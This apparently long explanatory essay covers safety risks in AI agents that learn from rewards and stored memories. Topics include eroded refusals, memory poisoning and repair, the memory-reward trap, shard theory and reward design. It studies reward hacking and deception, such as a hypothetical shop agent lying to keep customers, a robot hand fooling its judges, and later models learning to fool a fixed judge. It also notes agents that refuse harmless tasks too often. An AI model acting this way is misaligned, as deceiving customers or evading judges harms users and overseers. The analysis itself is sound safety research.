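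To check whether longer inputs were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experiences with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the BrowserART requests without memory, 51% with a memory that had grown during use, and 38% with the extra instructions. The other four models in this comparison showed a similar pattern, so the content of the records matters more than their length.

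The team also read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories were instructions for doing a task. Some described steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. Others were general, such as opening one thing and placing something in it. In the remaining cases, the memory only helped the model format its output correctly, which let it finish a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. These cases made up 5% of GPT-4o's changes on BrowserART, but 39% of Claude's in the household. Some of the responses counted as safe before learning were therefore safe only because the model couldn't complete the task, and any successful training would remove that kind of safety.

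The safety problem in this experiment came from the combination of selection and retrieval. The memory held only completed tasks, so it contained examples of acting but none of declining, and the agent retrieved some of them whatever the request. Retrieving more of them made GPT-4o less safe. Each record was useful for its own kind of task, so none deserved a lower score.

Zhao and colleagues also let agents learn from 50 harmful tasks. Records of carrying out these tasks made the agents behave worse. Records of refusing them kept GPT-4o's harmful actions down, even when mixed with records of compliance, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too often. So the model copied the kind of example it was shown, often even when the request didn't call for it.

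An agent that finds a note on how to light a stove and follows it seems similar to a person acting on an overlearned habit, because people can also act out of habit in situations where they would judge the action wrong. The men with hippocampal damage whom McCormick and colleagues tested are a less close parallel. They too were more reluctant to do harm than people with intact memories, but the healthy men approved of harm after imagining the lives it would save, and the agent does nothing like that when it follows the note.

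GPT-4o scored all these safety tests, including the tests of GPT-4o itself. Zhao and colleagues report that such scores correlate strongly with human judgements, so a large error in the overall trend is unlikely. It is much harder to estimate from these rates how much harm a deployed agent would do. The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, whereas the shop's agent might receive one a month. A deployed agent may also have protections that the tests leave out. Shao and colleagues recommend several, including human approval for important actions and a way to restore an earlier version of the memory. But a deployed agent may also keep learning for years, and nobody has tested for that long.

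### The memory-reward trap

Even with a perfect reward, an agent that gives every retrieved record the same credit will sometimes promote useless ones, as it did with the gift-wrap record in the kettle example. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call the worst case of this the memory-reward trap. They compare three averages:

- μ is the average reward on tasks for which the agent retrieved the record. This is what the score estimates.
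- v₁ is the average reward if the agent had to include the record.
- v₀ is the average reward if the agent had to leave it out, with the same tasks and the same other records.

The record's real contribution is θ = v₁ − v₀. A record is in the trap if

$$\theta \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu - v_0 > 0$$

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds at 60% of requests whether or not it reads a certain record, so v₀ and v₁ are both 0.6 and θ is 0. By chance, the record is worded like easy requests, and the agent succeeds at 90% of the requests for which it retrieves the record. The record's score then tends towards 0.9. Subtracting the agent's general success rate would still leave 0.3, even though θ is 0.

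More experience doesn't help. If the score is a plain average over n uses, and σ² is the variance of the reward, Yang and colleagues show that its expected squared distance from the real contribution is

$$(v_0 + a)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad a = \mu - v_1$$

Only the second term shrinks with use. In the example, it falls from 0.01 after 9 uses to 0.0001 after 900, while the first term stays at 0.81, so the agent becomes more certain of the wrong number.

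A common way to improve poor estimates is to try neglected options more often. Yang and colleagues tested this on MemRL, the scored-file agent from the performance tests, with a starting memory in which 10% of the entries were noise. Over ten rounds of operating-system tasks, the noisy entries received an average of 3.7 undeserved score increases. When the agent explored rarely used entries, the average rose to 7.2, and its success rate in the last round was 78.4%, compared with 79.2% without the added exploration. Exploring more had given the noisy entries more chances to be in use when a task succeeded.

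Their remedy keeps at most four scored records per task: the most efficient success, the first success that followed a failure, the failed attempt that has since proved most useful (if its score is high enough), and the latest failure. A new record can only replace an old one, so the rewards fall on fewer scores and fewer noisy records can remain. In the same test, noisy entries received 2.4 undeserved increases and success reached 82.0%. Across three benchmarks, the method averaged 75.3%, compared with 72.4% for MemRL. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they still use one reward per task and have not solved causal credit assignment, so the method limits how many wrong scores survive but does not correct how they arise.

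*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) takes a more direct approach by testing each memory before storing it. The agent returns to the decision the memory came from, and the system measures how strongly the memory now influences that decision and whether the influence fits a memory drawn from a success or a failure. On simulated household tasks, checking both fit and strength raised success by 28.6% relative to checking strength alone.

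Animals are partly protected by blocking, in which an animal that already predicts a reward from one cue learns little about a second cue presented with it. An agent that updates each record separately lacks this protection. But blocking does not protect a rat from a useless cue that appears mostly on good days before the rat has learned what makes them good.

None of these remedies would stop the shop's agent from telling customers that cancelling will wipe their order history. The lie keeps customers, so its contribution θ is positive and the lie isn't in the trap. Better credit assignment would distinguish the record of the lie more clearly from the harmless records that used to share its reward.

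### Warnings that earn no reward

An agent that selects memories by task performance alone could lose some that are important for safety but almost worthless for reward. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* about agents that retrain their own language models. They expect safety to be the first thing such a model loses under pressure to perform better at its tasks.

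Suppose the shop's agent has stored a method that includes checking a caller's identity before changing a delivery address. The check annoys some honest customers and lowers success from 90% to 88%. With success scored at +1 and failure at −1, the average reward falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Without the check, a thief gets a parcel in one request out of 1,000. If the shop scores that theft as an ordinary failure, it lowers the average reward by only 0.002. A theft would have to score more than 40 points below a success for the check to raise the average reward. And if the shop never traces the theft to the conversation, it scores the conversation as a success.

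Rules for tidying a memory can speed up the loss. The engine in *ElephantBroker* stops automatically recalling facts after repeated use without success, so it might stop recalling a record that leads to correct refusals if a refusal counts as a failed task. The four-record method keeps the most efficient success, so a version of the job without the identity check could replace the careful version and inherit its score. These risks follow from the rules as written, but nobody knows how often this happens because Yang and colleagues measured task success and noise, not safety.

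Consolidation can itself cause harm by turning scattered errors into a settled policy. According to *MemEvoBench*, agents accumulate mistaken memories and build them into stable lines of reasoning that violate safety norms. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that memories of experience may overfit to spurious successes and that stored procedures may preserve unsafe ways of working.

The brain seems to depend less on regular success to keep a memory, since the rats that Valdes's and Gillespie's teams recorded also reactivated unpleasant experiences and neglected places. A mind that rehearses such experiences is more likely to retain a warning it seldom needs. Such rehearsal does not guarantee good conduct, since an animal can also keep rehearsing a danger that has passed.

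An engineer could protect the identity check by taking it out of the competition for reward. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this kind of separation between the process that updates memories and the one that governs them. The proposal responds to the way errors persist and accumulate when an agent rewrites its own memory, whereas a mistake in ordinary document search affects one retrieval.

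### Repairing a corrupted memory

Forgetting can also make a memory safer, though the harder problem is choosing what to forget. *FSFM* (2026) takes human forgetting as a model because forgetting helps people think efficiently and regulate their emotions. It also points out that an agent that keeps everything will keep passwords and private data that an intruder could exploit.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair an agent's memory after an attacker has planted a few false records in it. Such records can multiply, because an agent that acts on one without penalty may count the action as a success and store it again. The repair method draws on research in people suggesting that a strong reminder strengthens an unwanted memory, while a weak or indirect one makes the memory fragile, so that it fades unless something reinforces it.

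The method works mainly offline. A retrieval system represents each record as a list of numbers, and the software adds a little random noise to every list. It then measures how similar the list remains to the original, how well it still stands out from the average record, and how much of its meaning appears to survive. Planted records tend to do worse on the combined measure. Those that fall well below the average gain a suspicion score s, and every record has a weight w between 0 and 1 that multiplies its similarity when the agent searches. A stable and useful record gains weight. Otherwise the weight decays:

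$$w \leftarrow w\,e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + k s)(1 - c)$$

The variable c, also between 0 and 1, reflects how useful and reliable the record has been in past tasks. The constant λ₀ sets the basic speed of forgetting, and k sets how strongly suspicion affects it. With λ₀ at 0.4 and k at 10, the best settings for one of the agents, a record with a suspicion of 0.5 and no history of usefulness drops from a weight of 1 to 0.09 in one cycle. If c is 0.9, it drops only to 0.79.

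Liu and colleagues tested the repair on agents that answer questions from health records and general knowledge. For a health-record agent running on GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 100% to 2.1%, and that of a second kind fell from 90.7% to 1.6%. The agent's accuracy on legitimate questions rose from 70.8% to 85.0% in the test of the first attack. The repair also did well in most other tests, but it was not always the best defense. On the general-knowledge questions, 12% of the second kind of attack still succeeded after the repair, while a separate model that audited the agent stopped them all. Accuracy on those questions also depended heavily on the settings, falling from 61.2% to 32.4% when k was too high.

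The software only loosely resembles human forgetting. In people, the memory that fades is an unwanted one, whereas the software disturbs all records alike and treats fragility as a sign of corruption, on the assumption that only a small fraction are corrupt. This makes sense for planted records, but the shop agent's record of its lie is a note from an ordinary conversation, with a long history of success. It would probably pass the noise test, and its usefulness would then push its weight towards 1. The identity check could fare worse because, as the equations are written, a sound record with no credit for usefulness loses a third of its weight in each cycle and has 14% left after five.

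Repairing the lie requires information that past reward does not contain. *MemEvoBench* reports a defence in which the agent looks up outside knowledge when it is uncertain and has a tool for correcting its memory. This worked significantly better than adding safety instructions to the agent's input. An engineer who recognises the lie in a text file can also delete the record, whereas a value network stores what it learns in its weights, and Lin and colleagues note that nobody can precisely reverse a change to a model's weights. When Shao and colleagues gave additional safety training to a model that had trained itself on its own tasks, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

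## The case for and against building AI values from reward and replay

In several of the safety tests, agents misbehaved because the reward measured the wrong thing. These failures leave open whether a better reward, combined with brain-like learning, could give an AI human values. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, think it could, because people seem to acquire their values in a similar way.

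### The argument from the human example

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Most people come to care about honesty, friendship and the welfare of others.
2. They acquire these concerns during their lives, in large part by learning from reward.
3. A similar learning process, with suitable rewards and experiences, would produce similar concerns in an AI.
4. Engineers can build such a process and supply suitable rewards and experiences.

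If all four claims are true, engineers can build an AI that shares human values. The argument is attractive because people are the only generally intelligent beings known to have such values. Anyone who thinks learning from reward must produce a schemer has to explain why children, who also learn from reward, usually don't become schemers.

Reward matters more to this argument than replay does. Replay can help a learner get more from a rare event, so a child who has been betrayed once may learn a good deal from going over it. But replay spreads whatever credit the reward gave, so it raises the value of a rewarded lie as readily as that of a rewarded kindness.

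### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have developed the part of the argument about humans in the most detail. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), host Daniel Filan introduced their shard theory as a perspective that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

CHAI's summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates a person's reward system. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, so they come more easily the next time the friend is nearby. Pope and Turner call such an influence on decisions a shard. Each shard acts only in certain contexts, and in their theory human values consist of many shards. When several are active, they compete, each making the person more likely to choose the kind of plan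 that earned reward before. This would explain why someone can be generous to friends and mean to strangers without noticing any contradiction.

The theory gives learning a large role because genes seem unable to specify most values directly. Each brain forms its concept of death through experience, in cells that no gene could locate in advance, so genes cannot simply connect that concept to fear. They can wire up simple signals, such as the taste of sugar, and leave the rest to learning. Critics point out that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replied to a similar point that genes can affect how a brain region learns without containing the attitudes it learns.

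If the theory is right, a person whose reward system responds to a friend's smile ends up caring about the friend, and an AI trained on reward might come to care about something other than reward. But the same process would reinforce telling a cruel joke about an absent colleague if the friend smiled at it, just as it reinforces the shop agent's lie. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object because this made the people judging it think it had picked the object up.

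Sceptics add that people learn to cooperate among others of roughly equal ability, who can often detect lies and punish them. A much more capable AI might not be caught or punished. Turner replied that other people's reactions matter only through the reinforcement they cause in the brain, and that engineers can deliver reinforcement directly. That is true, and it gives engineers more control than any parent has. But they still need to know when an answer was honest, and the robot's judges didn't. Shard theory describes how rewards might produce values, but it doesn't identify which rewards would produce good ones.

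### Values from language and culture

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives reward a smaller role. In an account he describes as speculative, human values are mainly concepts that people absorb from language and culture. Children constantly hear others call actions kind, fair or selfish. The cortex learns to predict such talk, much as a language model learns to predict text, and in doing so forms concepts of kindness and fairness. Reward then tags each concept as positive or negative, for instance when a parent praises a child for sharing.

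Millidge thinks these concepts matter most when life is comfortable. A starving person acts on hunger, but someone who is fed and safe gets few strong signals from innate circuits and often decides by asking what a person in their position should do. The tags also spread between concepts that occur together. If a voter feels warmly about one policy and keeps hearing it praised alongside another, they come to feel somewhat warmer about the second, even if the two have no logical connection. Millidge thinks much propaganda works this way.

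On this view, a language model trained on human writing already has the relevant concepts, and copying the brain's innate rewards would be a mistake because they often conflict with the values people profess. The remaining work is to tie reinforcement learning to the right concepts, and then to protect those concepts from attackers and from the AI's own search for loopholes.

But having a concept of how to behave is not enough. In Shao and colleagues' tests, models that evidently had some idea of how to behave still often copied past success. Language also doesn't seem to account for everything people care about. The amnesic patient Boswell preferred a person who had been kind to him, though he couldn't say why, and many mammals look after their young without words. Some people grew up with the same language as everyone else and know exactly what cruelty means, yet don't mind it. Culture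 may better explain which causes people take up than why they care about anyone.

### Heroin and the critic

Seth Herd, who has built computational models of decision-making in the brain, proposes that engineers concentrate on the critic. He suggests that human preferences may largely come from a critic in the brain. "Value" might then mean nearly the same thing for a person as for a reinforcement learner, an estimate of discounted future reward. On this view, when people say they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release. Herd cites scans in which the striatum responds to both money and social reward, and recordings in which monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a drink, even though the information cannot change the drink. He acknowledges that the precise recordings come from animals in simple tasks, and that nobody has direct data on how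 the system handles abstract ideas.

This design would appeal to engineers because they could look for the AI's values in one place. They could prompt an AI to think about human flourishing, find the internal signals this activates, and strengthen the connections from those signals to the critic. If the critic then governed which plans the AI pursued, this would be more direct than rewarding good behaviour and guessing what the AI had learned from it. Herd doesn't claim that this would solve alignment. Engineers would still have to decide what they wanted, find the right signals, and worry about the values shifting later.

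One objection to the proposal is that heroin would strongly excite almost anyone's reward system, yet most people don't want it. According to the objection, their refusal comes from everything they have learned so far and is stored in the actor, the part that chooses. An engineer who extracted only the reward circuitry from such a person's brain would get a device that rates heroin highly, but not the learned refusal.

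Herd replied that the critic trained the actor and also judges the outcomes a person imagines while planning. If the critic rates a drug's high at +10 and the years of withdrawal and theft that may follow at −50, a person who thinks of both gets a total of −40 and refuses the drug, while a person who thinks only of the high gets +10. Herd concluded that the information is in both the actor and the critic.

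The objection is stronger against reading the reward function than against reading the critic. Innate circuits would respond to heroin on first contact, but the critic holds learned values, so a person who has only heard about the drug can have learned to rate it very low. Herd's reply still concedes a lot, because he says the decision depends on which consequences come to mind, and a list of the critic's ratings would not reveal that. Accurate ratings also failed to produce good choices in the DreamerV3 agent, which lost the ability to do a task that its critic still rated correctly, and in people who take a drug they judge to be bad.

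Another worry is that if merely thinking of freedom releases dopamine, we might expect people to sit and think about freedom all day. Herd answers that real outcomes correct the critic. A hunter who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat is hungry by evening, so the critic learns that daydreams do not lead to food. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that this would be enough. He thought that a critic able to value anything would be too easy to short-circuit, and that people must have some fixed social drives to keep their critics on course. Even those drives could lead people wrong, since the members of a cult can keep rewarding one another with admiration.

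### The innate reward function

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks that the fixed drives are the main problem. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised up to 2026) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn as the brain does. In his view, values come from an innate reward function rather than from the learning algorithm. In people, this function is centred on the hypothalamus and the brainstem, old regions beneath the cortex that also regulate hunger and pain. He argues that all human desires, including compassion and a wish for justice, come directly or indirectly from it. Programmers could give a brain-like AI any reward function they liked, but Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write one that would make the AI care whether people live or die.

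*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives several reasons for tracing even high-minded desires to innate circuits. One involves MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games from reward. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This is a good argument that such a learner needs some reward, but it doesn't show that the reward has to be specifically about justice.

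Byrnes also cites studies of rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting and sociability. He expects the same in people. The finding supports innate roots for social behaviour, though a mouse retrieving its pups is very different from a person giving money to strangers. He also argues that a cortex that only learned to predict would have beliefs but no aims, based on a principle associated with the philosopher David Hume that no set of facts implies what ought to be.

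Millidge could accept most of this, since he also thinks a concept motivates people only after it has been associated with reward. The two accounts differ over how specialised that reward must be. Engineers might be able to use a simple reward if ordinary praise and comfort are enough to make a child care about kindness. But if caring about others requires a dedicated social drive, an AI trained on praise would probably learn to care about praise rather than about others.

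Byrnes also assumes that the cortex learns everything from scratch, and he acknowledges that many scientists disagree. Among the probable opponents he names are the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who think evolution gave the mind more specialised structure. If they are right, some of what makes people humane may lie outside the reward function, and an AI with a perfect copy of that function could still lack it.

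Byrnes is pessimistic about ordinary rewards chosen by programmers. His essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), argues that an agent which searches hard for whatever maximises its reward will be ruthless unless someone prevents it. For example, a reward for making a person happy favours drugging the person by force, and a penalty for lying in effect penalises only the lies that are caught.

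The shop example illustrates the last point. Suppose an honest answer keeps 40% of the customers who want to cancel, and the lie about the order history keeps 90%. With +1 for a customer who stays and −1 for one who leaves, honesty averages −0.2 and the lie 0.8. The shop now deducts 5 points for every lie it catches. If it catches 5% of them, the lie still averages 0.55. A subtler lie that it catches only 1% of the time averages 0.75. The penalty makes careful lying score higher than clumsy lying, and both still score higher than honesty. The shop would have to catch more than a fifth of the lies for honesty to score higher than lying.

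Byrnes accepts that today's language models are mostly not like this. He thinks they get most of their abilities from imitating human writing and pick up ordinary decency along with them. He doubts that imitation can take a system far beyond what people already know, and expects developers to use reward for that. Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language models' training, and that a system that starts by imitating humans might keep human-like goals as it becomes more capable.

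### Looking for the brain's own reward code

If Byrnes is right, neuroscientists could help by working out what the human reward function contains. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who commented on drafts of Byrnes's series, has made a related case for studying the brain's steering circuits, the innate parts that direct what the rest of the brain learns. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) is a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and many co-authors, including Marblestone. Its proposals include inferring the objectives that the brain's learning serves, training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, and building detailed simulations of brains.

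Byrnes wants researchers to reverse-engineer human social instincts, and he has raised "reward function design" to a priority in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He complains that reinforcement learning researchers have always focused more on maximising rewards than on what the rewards should be. Existing ideas include rewards for curiosity and methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour.

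Mapping the circuits behind compassion would not be enough to reproduce it in an AI. If compassion depends partly on innate responses to faces, voices and touch, engineers would need a substitute for those responses in an agent that reads text. People also differ widely in how much compassion they feel, and they can tamper with it using drugs that increase affection or deaden fear and pity in soldiers. An AI that could edit its own reward function could do this much more easily.

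### A means that becomes an end

A reward can go badly wrong if it also gives credit for steps toward the goal, even when its designers know what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If an assistant assumes she likes them when she eats them for her health, it will cook her more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

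The main example has three states, which fit a shop agent that handles rare and difficult faults. The agent waits 100 steps on average for a case. It then asks diagnostic questions, which use up some of the customer's patience, so the reward is −1. On the next step it fixes the fault, for a reward of 20, and goes back to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

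The learned value of asking questions is high although the reward is negative, because a repair comes next. Suppose the engineers use a reward that is 93% true reward and 7% value:

| | Waiting | Asking questions | Fixing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Correct value, compared with waiting | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Reward with 7% value mixed in | 0 | 0.37 | 19.99 |

An agent that goes through the whole cycle now earns a mixed reward of about 0.20 per step. An agent that asks questions forever and never fixes anything earns 0.37 per step. Maximising the mixed reward therefore leads to endless questions, which earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result in this example.

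Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the share of value in the mixture stays above some fixed minimum, however small, a large enough prize and a long enough wait will make the best policy for the mixed reward the worst for the true reward. The theorem covers only their three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can keep revisiting a state that is valuable only as a step towards them.

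Engineers can introduce such a mixture without noticing. One common way to learn a reward function is to have a person compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. People naturally consider where each clip leaves the agent, but the method assumes that they judge only what happens within the clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose this way and each clip contains a single step, the method learns value instead of reward, even with unlimited data. They cite an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps having patients resist their compulsions for a minute but never moves on to a cure, because cured patients leave therapy.

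Ordinary temporal-difference learning does not have this flaw. The prediction error contains the change in value, V(next) − V(now), so an agent gains from moving closer to a repair but gains nothing by staying there. If we ignore the discount, the changes add up to zero around any loop. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to add rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. A store of learned values therefore avoids this problem as long as the agent uses it only to predict and choose. The problem arises if engineers use the scores themselves as rewards, for example by training the shop's next model to produce conversations that look like its highest-scoring records.

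The human reward system seems to reward means as well as ends. Marklund and colleagues mention a common explanation of this kind for people's built-in desires for food and play, which affect reproduction only indirectly. People came to value such things for their own sake, whether or not they led to children. This is a problem for the argument from the human example, because it suggests that a process like ours produces agents who care about the steps their training happened to reward. Friendship may be one of those steps, and people are glad of it, but an engineer who repeated the process could not count on liking the result.

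### Scores and reasons

Even if the engineers avoid all this and the scores are accurate, it is doubtful whether a high score could ever be a reason to do something, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of it. An employee asked why she told a customer the truth might say that he had a decision to make and needed the facts. The shop's agent, going by its scores alone, could report only that similar replies have averaged 0.8. That average explains the agent's choice, as a low battery explains why a phone switched off, but it does not justify the choice.

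A score can be evidence of a reason, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. If the shop rewarded only answers that were both honest and helpful, a score of 0.8 would suggest that using the record tends to help people honestly, but the reason for using it would still be that it helps them. When the reward measures only whether customers stay, the score is evidence only about that.

In metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with what reasons are, some philosophers think that a person's reasons depend on that person's desires. If a learned score can function as a desire, an agent whose score favors lying might have a reason of its own to lie. Other philosophers think that reasons hold whatever anyone wants, in which case a score is at best a fallible guide to them.

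Human feelings also have a history in reward, so it is hard to dismiss an AI's scores because of their origin. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that discredits them. Loyalty to one's own group, for instance, may feel right because it helped our ancestors survive, and it would have helped them whether or not it was justified. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that solving the alignment problem requires dealing with these arguments on a wide range of technical and ethical approaches. They note that the alignment literature has ignored them.

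The difficulty affects the goal as well as the method. An AI that faithfully learned people's present values would also learn any that a sound debunking argument ought to remove. But if it followed such arguments consistently, it might discard values that its designers wanted it to keep. People can at least partly resolve this by asking where a feeling came from and whether they still stand by it. A score cannot correct itself this way, so in the shop's agent any such reflection would have to come from the language model.

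### Learning after deployment

A test or proof about an agent's values applies to the agent as it was at the time, and those values can change if the agent keeps learning. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes compares the training that programmers control to a childhood. Parents often shape how a child behaves at home, but the child then spends years in a distant city and takes up whatever habits and beliefs work there. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI will likewise settle into patterns that depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on its early training.

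Several commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* are more hopeful, at least about AI developed from language models. One thinks it more likely than not that developers can preserve a model's good character by first training it to act as an honest and considerate assistant would, then continuing this character training as it learns. This commenter also points out that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values. People also tend to notice when reaching a target harms something they care about, and they learn from that too.

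A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that each round of new learning replaces 1% of whatever determines an agent's behaviour. After 500 rounds, the original training accounts for only 0.7%. If a tenth of every round is character training, its share levels off at about 10%. Whether that is enough to maintain the agent's character depends on how strongly the rest of the training works against it.

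Byrnes doubts that character training would keep working as a model's weights drift from what it learned from human text. He thinks it works now because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest mostly are. If everyone who wrote such a promise had then lied, the same training would produce a liar. The further the weights drift, the less reason there is to expect the promise to make the model honest. Developers could instead have an unchanging copy of an early model judge the later model's behaviour. Byrnes expects that strong training against a fixed judge would teach the later model to fool it, and that weak training would not keep up with the drift.

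This dispute is about systems that could invent new fields of science unaided, and neither side has experimental results from such a system. Results from current agents partly support each side. Harmless experience weakened refusals in agents whose models were frozen, so drift doesn't require a ruthless objective or even a change in weights. Stored examples of refusal limited harmful behaviour, which suggests that continued good examples can help, though they make agents somewhat less useful.

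### What an inspector could read and change

No single test can cover an agent that keeps learning, so someone has to keep checking it. Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on reading what an AI has learned. Some of it may be impossible to put into words, like the instincts of a charming salesperson. There may be millions of items, and they keep changing. Finally, a company that pauses its AI for inspection may lose out to one that doesn't.

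A separate file of scored text eases some of these problems. The shop's records are in plain language, and a log can show which ones changed. If the file holds 10,000 records and the scores of 200 changed a lot this week, an inspector can read those 200 while the agent keeps working. The inspector can also run the agent with and without a suspicious record to see its effect. But a record that advises the agent to mention what the customer stands to lose might look like good service, and the file doesn't show how the model will interpret it. The file also doesn't contain the values that the frozen model acquired in its own training.

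A value network contains no sentences to read, but an inspector can test it in a way that resembles Herd's proposal. She can give the critic two versions of the same conversation, one with an honest reply and one with the lie, and compare the estimates. If the lie gets 0.8 and the honest reply −0.2, she has found the problem, possibly before any customer has heard the lie. But she has to think of the right comparison, and estimates for unfamiliar situations can be wrong, as they were for some of the imagined walks into lava.

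Changing a learned value is easy, but the change may not last. Suppose the inspector finds that the record of the lie has a score of 0.9 and resets the score to 0. If the agent uses the record three more times and the customer stays each time, the score rises back to 0.66. If she raises the record of an honest reply to 1, a single lost customer lowers it to 0.40. She can lock both scores or delete the lie, but the model may come up with a similar lie in a later conversation and save it as a new record. Only changing the reward would stop such lies from earning high scores, and a high score on a lie is a good sign that the reward needs changing.
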